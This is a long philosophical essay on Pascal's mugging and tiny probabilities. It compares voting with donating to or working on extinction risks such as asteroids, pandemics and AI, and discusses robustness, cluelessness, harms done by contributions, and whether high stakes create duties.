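| Lives the charity claims to save | Standard deviation of the error | Donor's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

A person who expects a claim's error to grow with its size is moved less by a claim of 1,000 lives than by a claim of 10. A mugger gains nothing by promising her a bigger reward, and Chappell likes this argument as a quick solution to Pascal's mugging.

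But the result depends heavily on the bell curve. On that curve, a project that saves 1,000 lives for $10,000 is about a thousand standard deviations from the average, so hardly any evidence could convince the donor that such a project exists. Suppose she instead assumes that one speculative project in a thousand is as good as its supporters claim. If 100 trillion people may live in the future, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that giving $10,000 to AI safety saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Even if those figures have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the gift still saves 10 lives in expectation, four times as many as the bed nets save. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on the same kind of generous prior.

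Lewis agrees that weak evidence calls for suspicion, but he would reflect that suspicion in the estimate itself. Someone who finds the whole subject of AI risk outlandish can reasonably lower her estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Lewis says she should then take the lower figure at face value and not discount it again for being speculative.

His advice makes a difference when the donor compares causes. If she cuts the 1 in 10 billion chance for AI by a factor of 1,000, she gets 1 in 10 trillion. That is still 3,600 times the chance from giving the same amount to asteroid detection, where the evidence is much better. If she gives to the telescopes only because their figure is better grounded, she is choosing what she believes is a much smaller chance. On Lewis's approach, she would have to cut the AI figure by a factor of more than 3.6 million to prefer the telescopes.

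Being unsure by several orders of magnitude doesn't by itself justify cutting her estimate so much. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10 billion, 1 in 10 trillion or 1 in 10 quadrillion. The average is about 1 in 30 billion, only three times lower than the highest figure. That figure accounts for nearly all of her estimate, so a critic will ask why she included it. If she did so only because an enthusiast proposed it, Karnofsky's argument gives her reason to think it much less likely to be right than the other two.

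### Doing without a single number

Some philosophers think that a person with so little evidence should keep a set of probabilities instead of settling on one, and should call one option better than another only if it is better on every probability in the set. If the donor's set runs from 1 in 10 billion to one in a quadrillion, and 100 trillion lives are at stake, her gift to AI safety saves between 10,000 lives and a tenth of a life. The bed nets save 2.5, so she can't say that either gift is better.

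Greaves and MacAskill answer that no reasonable set of probabilities would include a figure as low as one in a quadrillion. They admit this is less clear than their claim that nobody could reasonably adopt that figure as a single estimate. They also concede that they have no conclusive argument against someone with very different probabilities, but they think a probability can be unreasonable even without such an argument.

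Many people dislike unknown odds. In a well-known experiment, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they bet on, which doesn't fit expected utility theory. A donor with this preference, called ambiguity aversion, might choose bed nets over work on existential risk because the effects of bed nets are better known.

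Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world will go, not in how much she contributes. In their example, which uses the same urns, someone will already win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and can now add a $100 bet on black from either urn. If she bets on the unknown urn, one of her two bets is bound to win, so her total is no longer ambiguous. Nobody knows the present risk of extinction with any precision either, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that paying for pandemic preparedness makes that risk more uncertain. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though some philosophers defend it.

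### Telling the outlandish from the merely unlikely

Karnofsky's method discounts the mugger's promise but never quite dismisses it. Other philosophers want to let people refuse the mugger while still taking ordinary long shots seriously. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, compares two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for someone's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for the change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would still refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

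He first tries to explain this by how much a person would have to revise her picture of the world if the event happened. Ten heads in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, but it wouldn't change her picture, because coins land heads all the time. A working spell would overturn her beliefs about the laws of nature. On this version, she may ignore any event that would require a large enough revision.

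But she may be unsure which picture is right. Suppose she thinks string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories in physics, are equally likely to be true. In her garage she has built a device that, when switched on, will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is. It would clearly be wrong to switch on a device with a 50 percent chance of ending the world. Kaczmarek gives the destruction of the world a distance of 1 under string theory and 100 under its rival, for an average of 50.5. At that distance, the outcome still counts as fairly far-fetched, which would seem to leave her free to ignore the danger.

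Averaging can have stranger results. Another of his cases has three possible events and three models of the world, and a person may ignore any event whose average distance is above 100.

| Event | Model 1 (49% confidence) | Model 2 (49%) | Model 3 (2%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| E2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| E3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

She may ignore E1 and E3, which her two favourite models support, and act as though E2 were certain, even though the only model that supports E2 is one in which she has 2 percent confidence.

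Kaczmarek therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models instead of events. In his final version, an event is outlandish if it happens only in models that a person scarcely believes and that together get a tiny share of her confidence. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable, but it can happen in the models she believes most. The spell works only in models she would hardly have considered without the mugger's offer. So she may treat paying the mugger as a certain loss, while the warlord's offer needs a proper calculation.

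He leans towards letting people gamble on magic if they want to, but sees a difficulty. Suppose someone must choose between two equally unlikely magical bets, one with twice the reward of the other. If she may ignore any outlandish outcome she likes, she may ignore the larger reward, consider only the smaller one, and choose the worse bet. A rule against all such gambles would avoid this.

The proposal also works better against stories about spells than against Balfour's pint of beer. A plague, a vaccine laboratory and an unpaid electricity bill all fit into a sensible picture of the world, even if the story that connects them is absurd. Kaczmarek answers that muggers with ordinary-sounding stories must eventually claim more than any individual could realistically do if they keep raising the reward. But the man in the pub never has to claim that much, because the value of the pint comes from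 the number of people who may live in the future.

Martin Smith uses a slightly different test, which lets people ignore risks that would need too much explanation if they came about. Some ticket has to win a raffle, so a win needs no special explanation, however many tickets there are. A buyer therefore can't dismiss her chance of winning on Smith's grounds, and if the ticket is a bad buy, the reason must be its price. This makes it awkward for a critic to use Smith's theory while comparing the donor to a lottery player. Kaczmarek thinks that he and Smith disagree about Moonshot, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would need an explanation. He also suspects that his own theory works better when people are unsure what counts as normal.

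Other work casts doubt on the idea behind Kaczmarek's first version, that risk can be measured by the closeness of possible worlds. Ebert, Smith and Durbach argue that this measure is ill-suited to the purposes for which people need a notion of risk, and they explore using normalcy alongside probability. Tomi Francis and Petra Kosonen have also examined the idea that people should ignore outlandish possibilities rather than all improbable ones.

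### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

These ideas are useful for judging how an act is supposed to work, as well as the danger itself. In Thornley's story, the chance of hell is 50 percent, so the outlandish part is the stranger who can control God's coin. A donor who pays for a telescope or a researcher's salary relies only on the ordinary fact that people sometimes find what they are looking for.

| Danger | Evidence for the donor's chance | Would the catastrophe upset a normal picture of the world? |
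|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Good for how often large ones hit, poor for whether everyone would die and how much a warning would help | No |
| Pandemic | A long record of outbreaks, but none that came close to killing everybody | No, though one that left no survivors would need a good deal of explanation |
| AI | Expert opinion and argument | People disagree |

Greaves and MacAskill call asteroids their most scientifically robust case, but even there astronomy supplies only part of the calculation. The chance that an impact would kill everyone and the benefit of a warning are both assumptions. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the final figure could be off by a factor of 100 either way. For pandemics, published estimates of the risk alone differ by a factor of 12,000. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill base their figure for what safety work achieves only on their own judgement.

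So none of the three has the kind of support that a vote in New Hampshire has. Lewis admits that work on such risks usually involves reaching further from the evidence, but he thinks rough comparisons can still help, such as checking how often people who raised grave concerns about a new technology turned out to be right. That requires deciding which past warnings are similar enough to count, and two honest people could choose quite different ones.

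The disagreement about AI is partly about what sort of world we live in. Some well-informed people think that machines could escape human control within decades, and others regard this as science fiction. Kaczmarek says that if physicists proved loop quantum gravity tomorrow, string theory would soon look absurd and not just mistaken. The two sides in the argument about AI may already see each other's views this way. On his principle, sceptics may ignore the danger, but people who take it seriously have to factor it into their decisions.

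An undecided donor has to divide her confidence between the two sides. If she gives the worried side 5 percent, she can hardly call the danger outlandish. She can't dismiss it by splitting that 5 percent into thousands of detailed scenarios, each with a negligible share, because Kaczmarek adds the shares together. But he doesn't say how small the total must be before she may ignore it, so his view has a vague threshold of its own. She also can't use his view to determine whether 5 percent was the right amount to give.

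### When a contribution may do harm

The mugger's offer has another weakness, which doesn't depend on how far-fetched it is. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. They think a person may discount a tiny chance of a great reward when many other possibilities are symmetric with it. For instance, some being might torture a quadrillion people because Pascal gave in to a threat. If he has no more reason to expect the reward than the torture, the two roughly cancel.

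A donor can answer that her gift is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose she estimates that a project has a 6 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 5 in 10 million chance of causing one, which leaves a net chance of 1 in 10 million of preventing one. If the true figures are 5.4 and 5.5, each 10 percent away from her estimates, the project is slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, and she would do better to keep her money. Errors that small are hard to rule out, since hardly anybody claims to know these probabilities to within a factor of ten.

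Fortunately, some errors affect both figures in the same way. If she has overestimated the organisation's influence tenfold, both chances are ten times too high, and the net chance is 1 in 100 million, which is smaller but still positive. We can separate the two kinds of error by writing the net chance as

m × (2q − 1),

where m is the chance that the project matters in either direction and q is the chance that it helps if it does matter. In the example, m is 11 in 10 million and q is 6/11, or about 55 percent. A donor can be wildly wrong about m and still be right to give, but she can't afford to be on the wrong side of 50 percent about q.

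The formula applies to voters as well. If a voter picks the better candidate with probability q, and a bad choice would do as much harm as a good choice would do good, her vote is worth 2q − 1 of its face value. At q = 0.6, that is 20 percent. The average American vote with an expected value of $500 to the country is then worth $100, and a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election becomes a net chance of 1 in 5 million. At q = 0.5 the vote is worth nothing. (She may do better than this if it is easier to tell the candidates apart when more depends on the choice.)

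This affects voters most in the elections where their votes are most likely to count. If one candidate is better for the country and the race is nearly tied, about half the voters are backing the wrong one, so a voter chosen at random would have a q of about 0.5. To claim a higher q, she needs some reason to think that she judges candidates better than the average voter does. Many people think they do, and some of them must be right. But a vote can still have a well-grounded chance of deciding an election and a poorly grounded chance of improving the result.

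One of Thornley's readers raised the same problem about AI safety in 2026. The reader agreed with him that one person's chance of averting a catastrophe may be large enough to matter, but pointed out that a small chance of averting one comes with a small chance of causing one. Thornley's mugger, by contrast, either fixes the coin or does nothing. According to the reader, most people who work in the field believe that some respected projects are raising the risk, but they disagree about which ones. For example, research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might also make them more profitable, and so bring more dangerous systems sooner.

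How much this should worry a donor depends on how the disagreement is spread. Suppose she trusts all researchers equally. If there are ten approaches and a different tenth of the field considers each one harmful, she should put q at 90 percent for every approach, which leaves 80 percent of the face value. But if half the field thinks an approach helps and half thinks it does equal harm, giving to it has no expected benefit. In both cases, researchers could sincerely say that respected work is making things worse.

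### Cluelessness

Philosophers have a more general worry about whether our actions do good or harm. A trip to the shops may hold up a stranger for a few seconds and so change which child he later conceives. One of that child's descendants might be a tyrant. Nearly everything we do probably has consequences like this, and they may well be larger than the ones we can foresee. If so, it can seem pointless to base any decision on its results.

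Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the worry is exaggerated in trivial cases. The trip is no more likely to lead to a tyrant than staying at home, so the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. She was more troubled by cases where there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research that also helps AI developers build stronger systems seems to be one of these cases.

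In defending longtermism, she and MacAskill reply that money for AI safety may make AI safer, as intended. They accept that the uncertainties are severe, but say it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that the money is no more likely to help than to backfire. This is a good answer to someone who compares the gift to a trip to the shops, since people who try to do something usually make it more likely, but it is weaker against Thornley's reader, who has in mind a particular way the work may backfire.

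It also leaves the size of q open. If q is above 50 percent, huge stakes can make up for a small margin. With 100 trillion lives at stake and a 1 in 10 billion chance of mattering, a $10,000 gift saves 200 lives in expectation if q is 51 percent, far more than the 2.5 that the bed nets save. But if q is 49 percent, the gift loses 200 lives in expectation, because large stakes multiply harm as much as benefit.

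Well-meaning people have been wrong about the direction before. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the benefits of modern science and might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Our own understanding probably has gaps that are just as serious. Greaves and MacAskill don't think this calls for a different decision theory. They argue that a person can only act on what she knows, that she can set aside some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and that the options she knows about aren't bad just because she doesn't know the best ones. These are good reasons to think the donor can be rational despite her ignorance. However, the medieval longtermists could have said the same, so she should probably keep her estimate of q modest.

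A donor can't avoid the problem by giving to the malaria charity, at least if she counts future people. Saving lives now will affect population, politics and economic growth for a long time. If $10,000 of bed nets changed the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 trillion, up or down, the expected effect would be 10 of 100 trillion future lives, four times the 2.5 lives saved directly. Greaves and MacAskill set these indirect effects aside in their comparison. A donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore most of these effects, and for her the evidence about bed nets is much better than any evidence on extinction.

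A gift that reduces extinction risk can still do harm, because preventing extinction is good only if the future that follows is good. According to *Summary*, Kosonen sees a non-negligible probability that suffering makes the value of the world negative overall. If a good future is 90 percent likely and a bad one would be equally bad, the gift's expected value falls by another fifth, so a gift with a q of 0.6 keeps 16 percent of its face value instead of 20. Greaves and MacAskill note that some work on AI avoids this problem. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist in any case, improving it is worthwhile whether or not its existence is good.

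### What could settle the direction

A rough calculation is enough to judge some projects. A telescope that looks for asteroids can hardly cause an impact by itself, but a system that deflects them could if somebody misused it in the way Thorstad describes. The remaining natural risk from the largest asteroids is about 1 in 150 million per century, which is the most that even a perfect system could remove. If there is more than a 1 in 150 million chance per century that somebody will misuse the system to cause an equally deadly impact, it is better not to build it until an asteroid is on its way. Nobody can measure the chance of misuse, but putting it below that figure would take some confidence.

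We can observe more in the case of pandemics. Better hospitals and faster testing have few obvious ways of making an outbreak worse, and their effects on ordinary diseases show up within a few years. Experiments on dangerous viruses are harder to judge because they may lead to a vaccine but may also let the virus escape. Records of laboratory accidents would help in estimating the risk of escape, as would a list of vaccines that came from such experiments in estimating the benefit.

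For AI, a donor could look for evidence about the specific way a project might backfire. If the fear is that safety research speeds up the development of more powerful systems, she can ask how often developers have used such research for that purpose, and whether they would soon have found the same methods without it. It would also help if supporters and opponents of an approach said in advance what results would change their minds. None of this would show directly whether the project lowers the risk of extinction, and people could still disagree about whether good early results predict a good outcome.

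Such research could be worth more than the project itself. In the earlier example, the project had a 6 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 5 in 10 million chance of causing one. Suppose a study could show whether the project is the helpful kind or the harmful kind. If donors then paid for it only when it was helpful, the net chance would rise from 1 in 10 million to 6 in 10 million. A real study would be less reliable, but Greaves and MacAskill make a similar case for spending money on research into which interventions work, or saving it until somebody knows more. They add that later governments and donors must take notice of the results.

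## Whether people's reasons for voting carry over to costlier choices

Even if a donor is sure that her project does more good than harm, the comparison with voting supports her gift only if people approve of voting for a reason that also applies to it. Surveys suggest that many don't. Jason Brennan reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) that most citizens of democracies believe they have a moral duty to vote, and tend to believe this even when their candidate has no serious chance of winning. Most also seem to think that turning out fulfills the duty, perhaps even if they cast a blank ballot. A blank ballot can't help elect the better candidate, so anyone who approves of casting one must have another reason.

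### What people may be approving of

People may vote to express themselves. Brennan compares voters to sports fans who paint their faces in the team's colours, or cheer while watching the game alone at home, knowing they won't change the score. A donor can also express her concern for humanity, but giving $10 would do that about as well as giving $10,000.

Fairness is a more promising reason. If a university asks people to keep off newly planted grass, one person's footsteps won't kill it, but it would be unfair for her to walk across while everybody else goes round. Similarly, people who don't vote enjoy the government that voters provide without helping to provide it. One could say the same of people who benefit from the search for asteroids and pay nothing towards it. But each person's fair share of this work is small. If a billion people in rich countries split the $1 billion that Greaves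 and MacAskill imagine spending on AI safety, each would owe $1.

Maskivker (2021), in *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit*, argues that people must help others when doing so doesn't require too great a sacrifice, and that this duty is no weaker when the help takes many people. In one example, a man is beating a passenger on a train. No rider can be sure of stopping him alone, but all the riders together could do it easily, so they have a duty to act together. She argues that citizens likewise have a duty to vote carefully to prevent bad government. Although one voter's chance of deciding an election is virtually zero, in her view a vote gets its value from the larger effort it belongs to. She adds that one person's taxes make no noticeable difference to the state either, yet most of us think that person should pay.

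This account doesn't rely on the chance of deciding the result, but it might still help the donor if preventing a catastrophe is also a common pursuit. However, Maskivker supports it with a passage from Parfit's 1984 book, and Parfit later withdrew its appeal to the group. The duty she defends also covers only a fair share. She says nobody has to recycle other people's rubbish when they fail to do it themselves. Someone who devotes her career to a danger that most people ignore is doing far more than her share.

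Brennan's main objection to arguments for a duty to vote is what he calls the particularity problem. A person who ought to help society can vote, but she can also volunteer, make art or do a productive job, so why must she vote? As Brennan summarizes it, Maskivker's reply is in effect "Why not both?" That is a good answer when the act takes an hour, but it doesn't help someone who can choose only one career or has only $10,000 to give.

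Maskivker also uses one of Brennan's arguments against him. Brennan thinks careless voting is wrong even though a single bad vote changes nothing, just as it is wrong to fire the 101st bullet at a child whom a hundred others are already shooting. Maskivker replies that if a bad vote can be wrong without changing the result, a good vote can be worthwhile without changing it. However, while a person can avoid taking part in any collective harm, nobody can join every good cause.

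Other reasons for voting depend on small chances or small effects. One of Thornley's readers rejected the comparison between voting and AI safety because every voter helps to maintain democracy, whoever wins. Another pointed out that each vote changes the totals, which may influence policy. But if democracy collapses when turnout falls below some level, one voter has only a tiny chance of keeping turnout above it, and if the danger grows gradually, her vote reduces it by a tiny amount. Some people think the totals matter because a large majority gives the winner a "mandate" that makes her more effective in office. Brennan says political scientists have tested this idea and now reject it. Even if it were true, for this reason to justify voting, a voter whose time is worth $15 would have to believe that her one vote added $15 worth of effectiveness. Anyone who votes for these reasons can hardly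 object to the donor just because the donor's effect is small or unlikely.

### A good reason that few people act on

People may not wear seat belts to avoid being killed either, as Greaves and MacAskill suspected about short trips. If a driver has 40 years left to live, the belt's 1 in 1.5 billion chance of saving her on a one-mile drive adds an average of 0.8 seconds to her life, about as long as the belt takes to fasten. The belt also prevents injuries, but she probably puts it on out of habit or because the law requires it.

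The altruistic case for voting can be sound even if most voters have other motives, just as preventing decay is a good reason to brush your teeth even though plenty of people may brush for fresh breath. Some people do seem to act on the altruistic case. A Californian who spends October campaigning in Pennsylvania could express herself and do her civic duty at home, but she travels because her work is more likely to affect the result there, and few people would call her foolish. This makes Wiblin's campaign volunteer a better comparison for the donor than the ordinary voter is.

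This reply weakens the defender's appeal to voting. If most people approve of voting for other reasons, their approval is little evidence that small chances are worth acting on. The altruistic argument then has to be convincing by itself, and if it is, the donor can apply it to her gift without mentioning elections. Voting is still a useful worked example, because the odds are better known.

### What an act costs and what it displaces

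Voting takes an hour and fastening a seat belt takes a second, but a career takes most of a working life. A reader who commented on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* thought this difference was important. Pascal's original wager requires people to devote much of their lives to a religion and make themselves believe something they think is false. To this reader, that would seem Pascalian even if the religion had a 1 percent chance of being true. People who spend their careers on extinction risk likewise put most of their altruistic effort into something that will probably make no difference, and part of the reader wanted a career that would probably make things much better. In 2026 one of Thornley's readers asked how large the chance must be to justify a career rather than a small precaution like a seat belt or insurance.

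The usual answer is that expected value already takes cost into account. Brennan, for example, subtracts the cost of voting, including whatever else the voter could have done with the time, from a vote's expected benefit. A costlier act needs a better chance of success or a higher stake, but a low chance doesn't count against it beyond lowering its expected value. Lewis accepts that if existential risks are as remote as a bridge collapse, working on them may not be the best thing a person can do. He thinks that depends on how the person values the future and what else they could do, and that Pascal's mugging should not be the reason for rejecting the work.

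The burden on the person herself may grow faster than the number of hours, though. Most people would hardly miss one free evening but would be miserable if they gave up all of them. A careful calculation can include this, but multiplying the value of one hour by 80,000 leaves it out.

On the other hand, a career may not be much of a sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate called Adam who can train either as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. He will work for decades either way and may enjoy both jobs equally. If he chooses AI safety, most of the loss falls on the people he would have helped as an economist.

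Voting also takes time that could do good in other ways. At $4,000 per life, $30 worth of bed nets saves 0.0075 lives. On the earlier assumptions, an average American vote in 2008 was worth $500 to the country. A voter who could turn her hour into a $30 donation should therefore do so, unless she values saving a life at less than about $67,000. The philosopher Christopher Freiman, whose argument Brennan describes, concludes that voting is an ineffective form of altruism and that people should support charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Few people hold voters to this standard, perhaps because most voters would have spent the hour on themselves. So people can approve of voting without thinking it is the best use of an hour.

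### Limiting the sacrifice without a threshold

Lewis's and Thornley's readers may want to accept a one-in-a-billion chance when it takes a second and refuse it when it takes a career. Maximizing expected value is consistent with this if the stakes are modest, but not if they are large enough. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, an online post by someone who thinks existential risk is important, gives an example with large stakes. If 10²⁴ people may live in the future, spending the entire US GDP to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 200 trillion is as cost-effective as giving to the best malaria charities.

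One way to avoid such results is to limit how much people are morally required to sacrifice. For instance, a person might think she must give a tenth of her income and no more. This limit applies whether the benefits are unlikely or certain, so she doesn't have to ignore any probability. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be an absolute cap on required sacrifice, but they think the vast majority of people in rich countries are nowhere near it. A cap also leaves open where she should give the tenth.

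*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* recommends dividing resources among different views of what matters, much as investors hold a mixture of assets. A donor might put 30 percent of her giving towards reducing existential risk and spend the rest on people alive today. A mugger who promised her a huge reward could then get at most the 30 percent, but he might get all of it, because the rule doesn't cover how to choose among long shots. A career is harder to divide than a budget, although a group can send some of its members into each field.

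The post also suggests that work on existential risk should look fairly attractive even if we count only people now alive and perhaps the next few generations. This limits the stakes instead of the probability. The strictest version counts only the eight billion people alive today. If we also require an act to do as much good as spending its cost on bed nets, the smallest acceptable chance of preventing extinction depends on that cost.

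| Cost of the act | Lives the same money would save through bed nets | Smallest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.0075 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| $10,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 3.2 billion |
| $4 million (a career) | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |

This gives Thornley's reader an answer. A career needs a much better chance than a small gift does to be justified, but any probability, however small, can justify a small enough sacrifice. Leaving out later generations is harder to defend. The post's reason is that nobody knows how large or how good the far future will be, but that seems to be a reason to give it less weight, not none. If 100 trillion lives count, the career needs only a 1 in 100 billion chance.

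### Whether high stakes create a duty

Greaves and MacAskill believe that people are often required to do what is best for the far future, and that one need not be a consequentialist to agree. Their premise is that when the stakes are very high, a person ought to choose one of the best options, as long as it breaks no serious moral prohibition and overrides only minor personal freedoms. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that decisions about where to give or work today meet these conditions.

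Some philosophers accept that the total stakes are high but deny that totals determine our duties. Greaves and MacAskill cite T. M. Scanlon and Johann Frick, among others, for the view that small expected benefits to each of a great many people can't add up to an obligation. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates the idea with a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but doing so will make all the passengers very late. It seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are, even if their delays add up to something worse than his death. One explanation is that we should compare people's claims one by one, or add them together only when each is strong enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side.

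Curran then describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die. He could instead spend the money on AI security research that lowers the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation and the treatment saves ten. But the treatment saves each patient from almost certain death, whereas the research lowers each citizen's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million.

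Arthur might reply that if the catastrophe happens, its victims will be just as dead as the patients. Curran considers this way of counting by outcomes in a case with five doses of a medicine. Bernard will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. The doses could instead protect five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise develop the fatal disease. Bernard's claim is five times as strong as anyone else's if we go by each person's prospects. But one of the five is certain to die without the medicine, so if we go by outcomes, that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's.

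Judging by outcomes favours programmes that reduce many separate risks. If each of the 100 million citizens faced an independent danger, Arthur's money would almost certainly save somebody. But the AI catastrophe in his case would strike the whole country or nobody, so the research has only a 1 in 2 million chance of saving anyone. Curran discounts a claim based on an outcome according to how much the act changes that outcome's probability, so the citizens' claims are weak on this method too.

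Greaves and MacAskill answer that the objection proves too much. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. Each of these people can offer any other person only a tiny expected benefit. Yet in at least some of these cases the person is clearly required to act, and they think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

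The voter and the protester may instead owe a fair share of a common effort, if they owe anything, and the person cutting emissions may have a duty to stop contributing to harm. The soldier is the hardest case for the critic, because he risks his life for a tiny improvement in each compatriot's prospects. He too may owe a fair share, but it is hard to explain why he owes so much without mentioning how many people would suffer under an invasion.

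In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these people gives up an opportunity to save many identified lives, and that a choice between the near and the far future may differ in this respect. A variation on one of Brennan's cases shows how much this could matter. A voter has a 1 in a billion chance of electing a candidate who will prevent a war that would kill two billion people. On her way to the polls she sees a toddler drowning, and if she stops to help, she will arrive too late to vote. Her vote would save two lives in expectation and stopping would save one. Most people would still think she must stop, so the example no longer supports Greaves and MacAskill.

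The footnote weakens their argument most in the case they consider clearest, where a person has already decided how much to donate and only has to choose a cause. They say she gives up least, which is true of her own interests, but her gift to AI safety is also the most likely to replace one that would have saved somebody else's life. The four examples better fit a donor who would otherwise spend the money on a holiday, because she, like the voter, makes only a modest personal sacrifice.

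A defender can reply that bed nets don't save identified people either. Suppose $10,000 of nets protects 2,000 children, 2.5 of whom would otherwise die (the figures are invented). Nobody knows which ones, so each child has a 1 in 800 chance of being saved. This makes the malaria charity less like the drowning toddler or Arthur's patients. But $10,000 for AI safety gives each person alive today only a 1 in 10 billion chance, so each child's claim is still 12.5 million times as strong. And if we go by outcomes rather than chances, the nets will probably save somebody. So the objection no longer depends on knowing who the victims are, but it still holds for anyone who thinks that weak claims can't add up to outweigh much stronger ones.

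### Permitted, reasonable, required or best

*Must Good Samaritans Vote* (2021), a reply to Maskivker on a philosophy blog, describes her principle as a duty to help others at a "low and non-repeating cost", as when one can rescue a drowning child with a single pull. A large gift every year doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a career in AI safety, except perhaps for someone who would enjoy it as much as any other. So even if voting is a duty, someone can consistently believe that nobody has to become a safety researcher.

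A person may choose a demanding career in reducing existential risk even if morality doesn't require it, just as she may run into a burning building to save someone when nobody could blame her for waiting outside. If the altruistic case for voting is sound, her choice isn't foolish merely because she will probably make no difference. To show that the career is also better than the alternatives, she needs to estimate what each would achieve and have some way of comparing them.

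Curran argues that scepticism about adding up small claims counts against the permissibility of long-term projects as well as any obligation to fund them. On this view, Arthur may do wrong if he funds the research and lets the patients die. A defender of the research can point out that it is permissible to vote for the sake of a tiny chance, but nobody dies because someone votes in an ordinary election.
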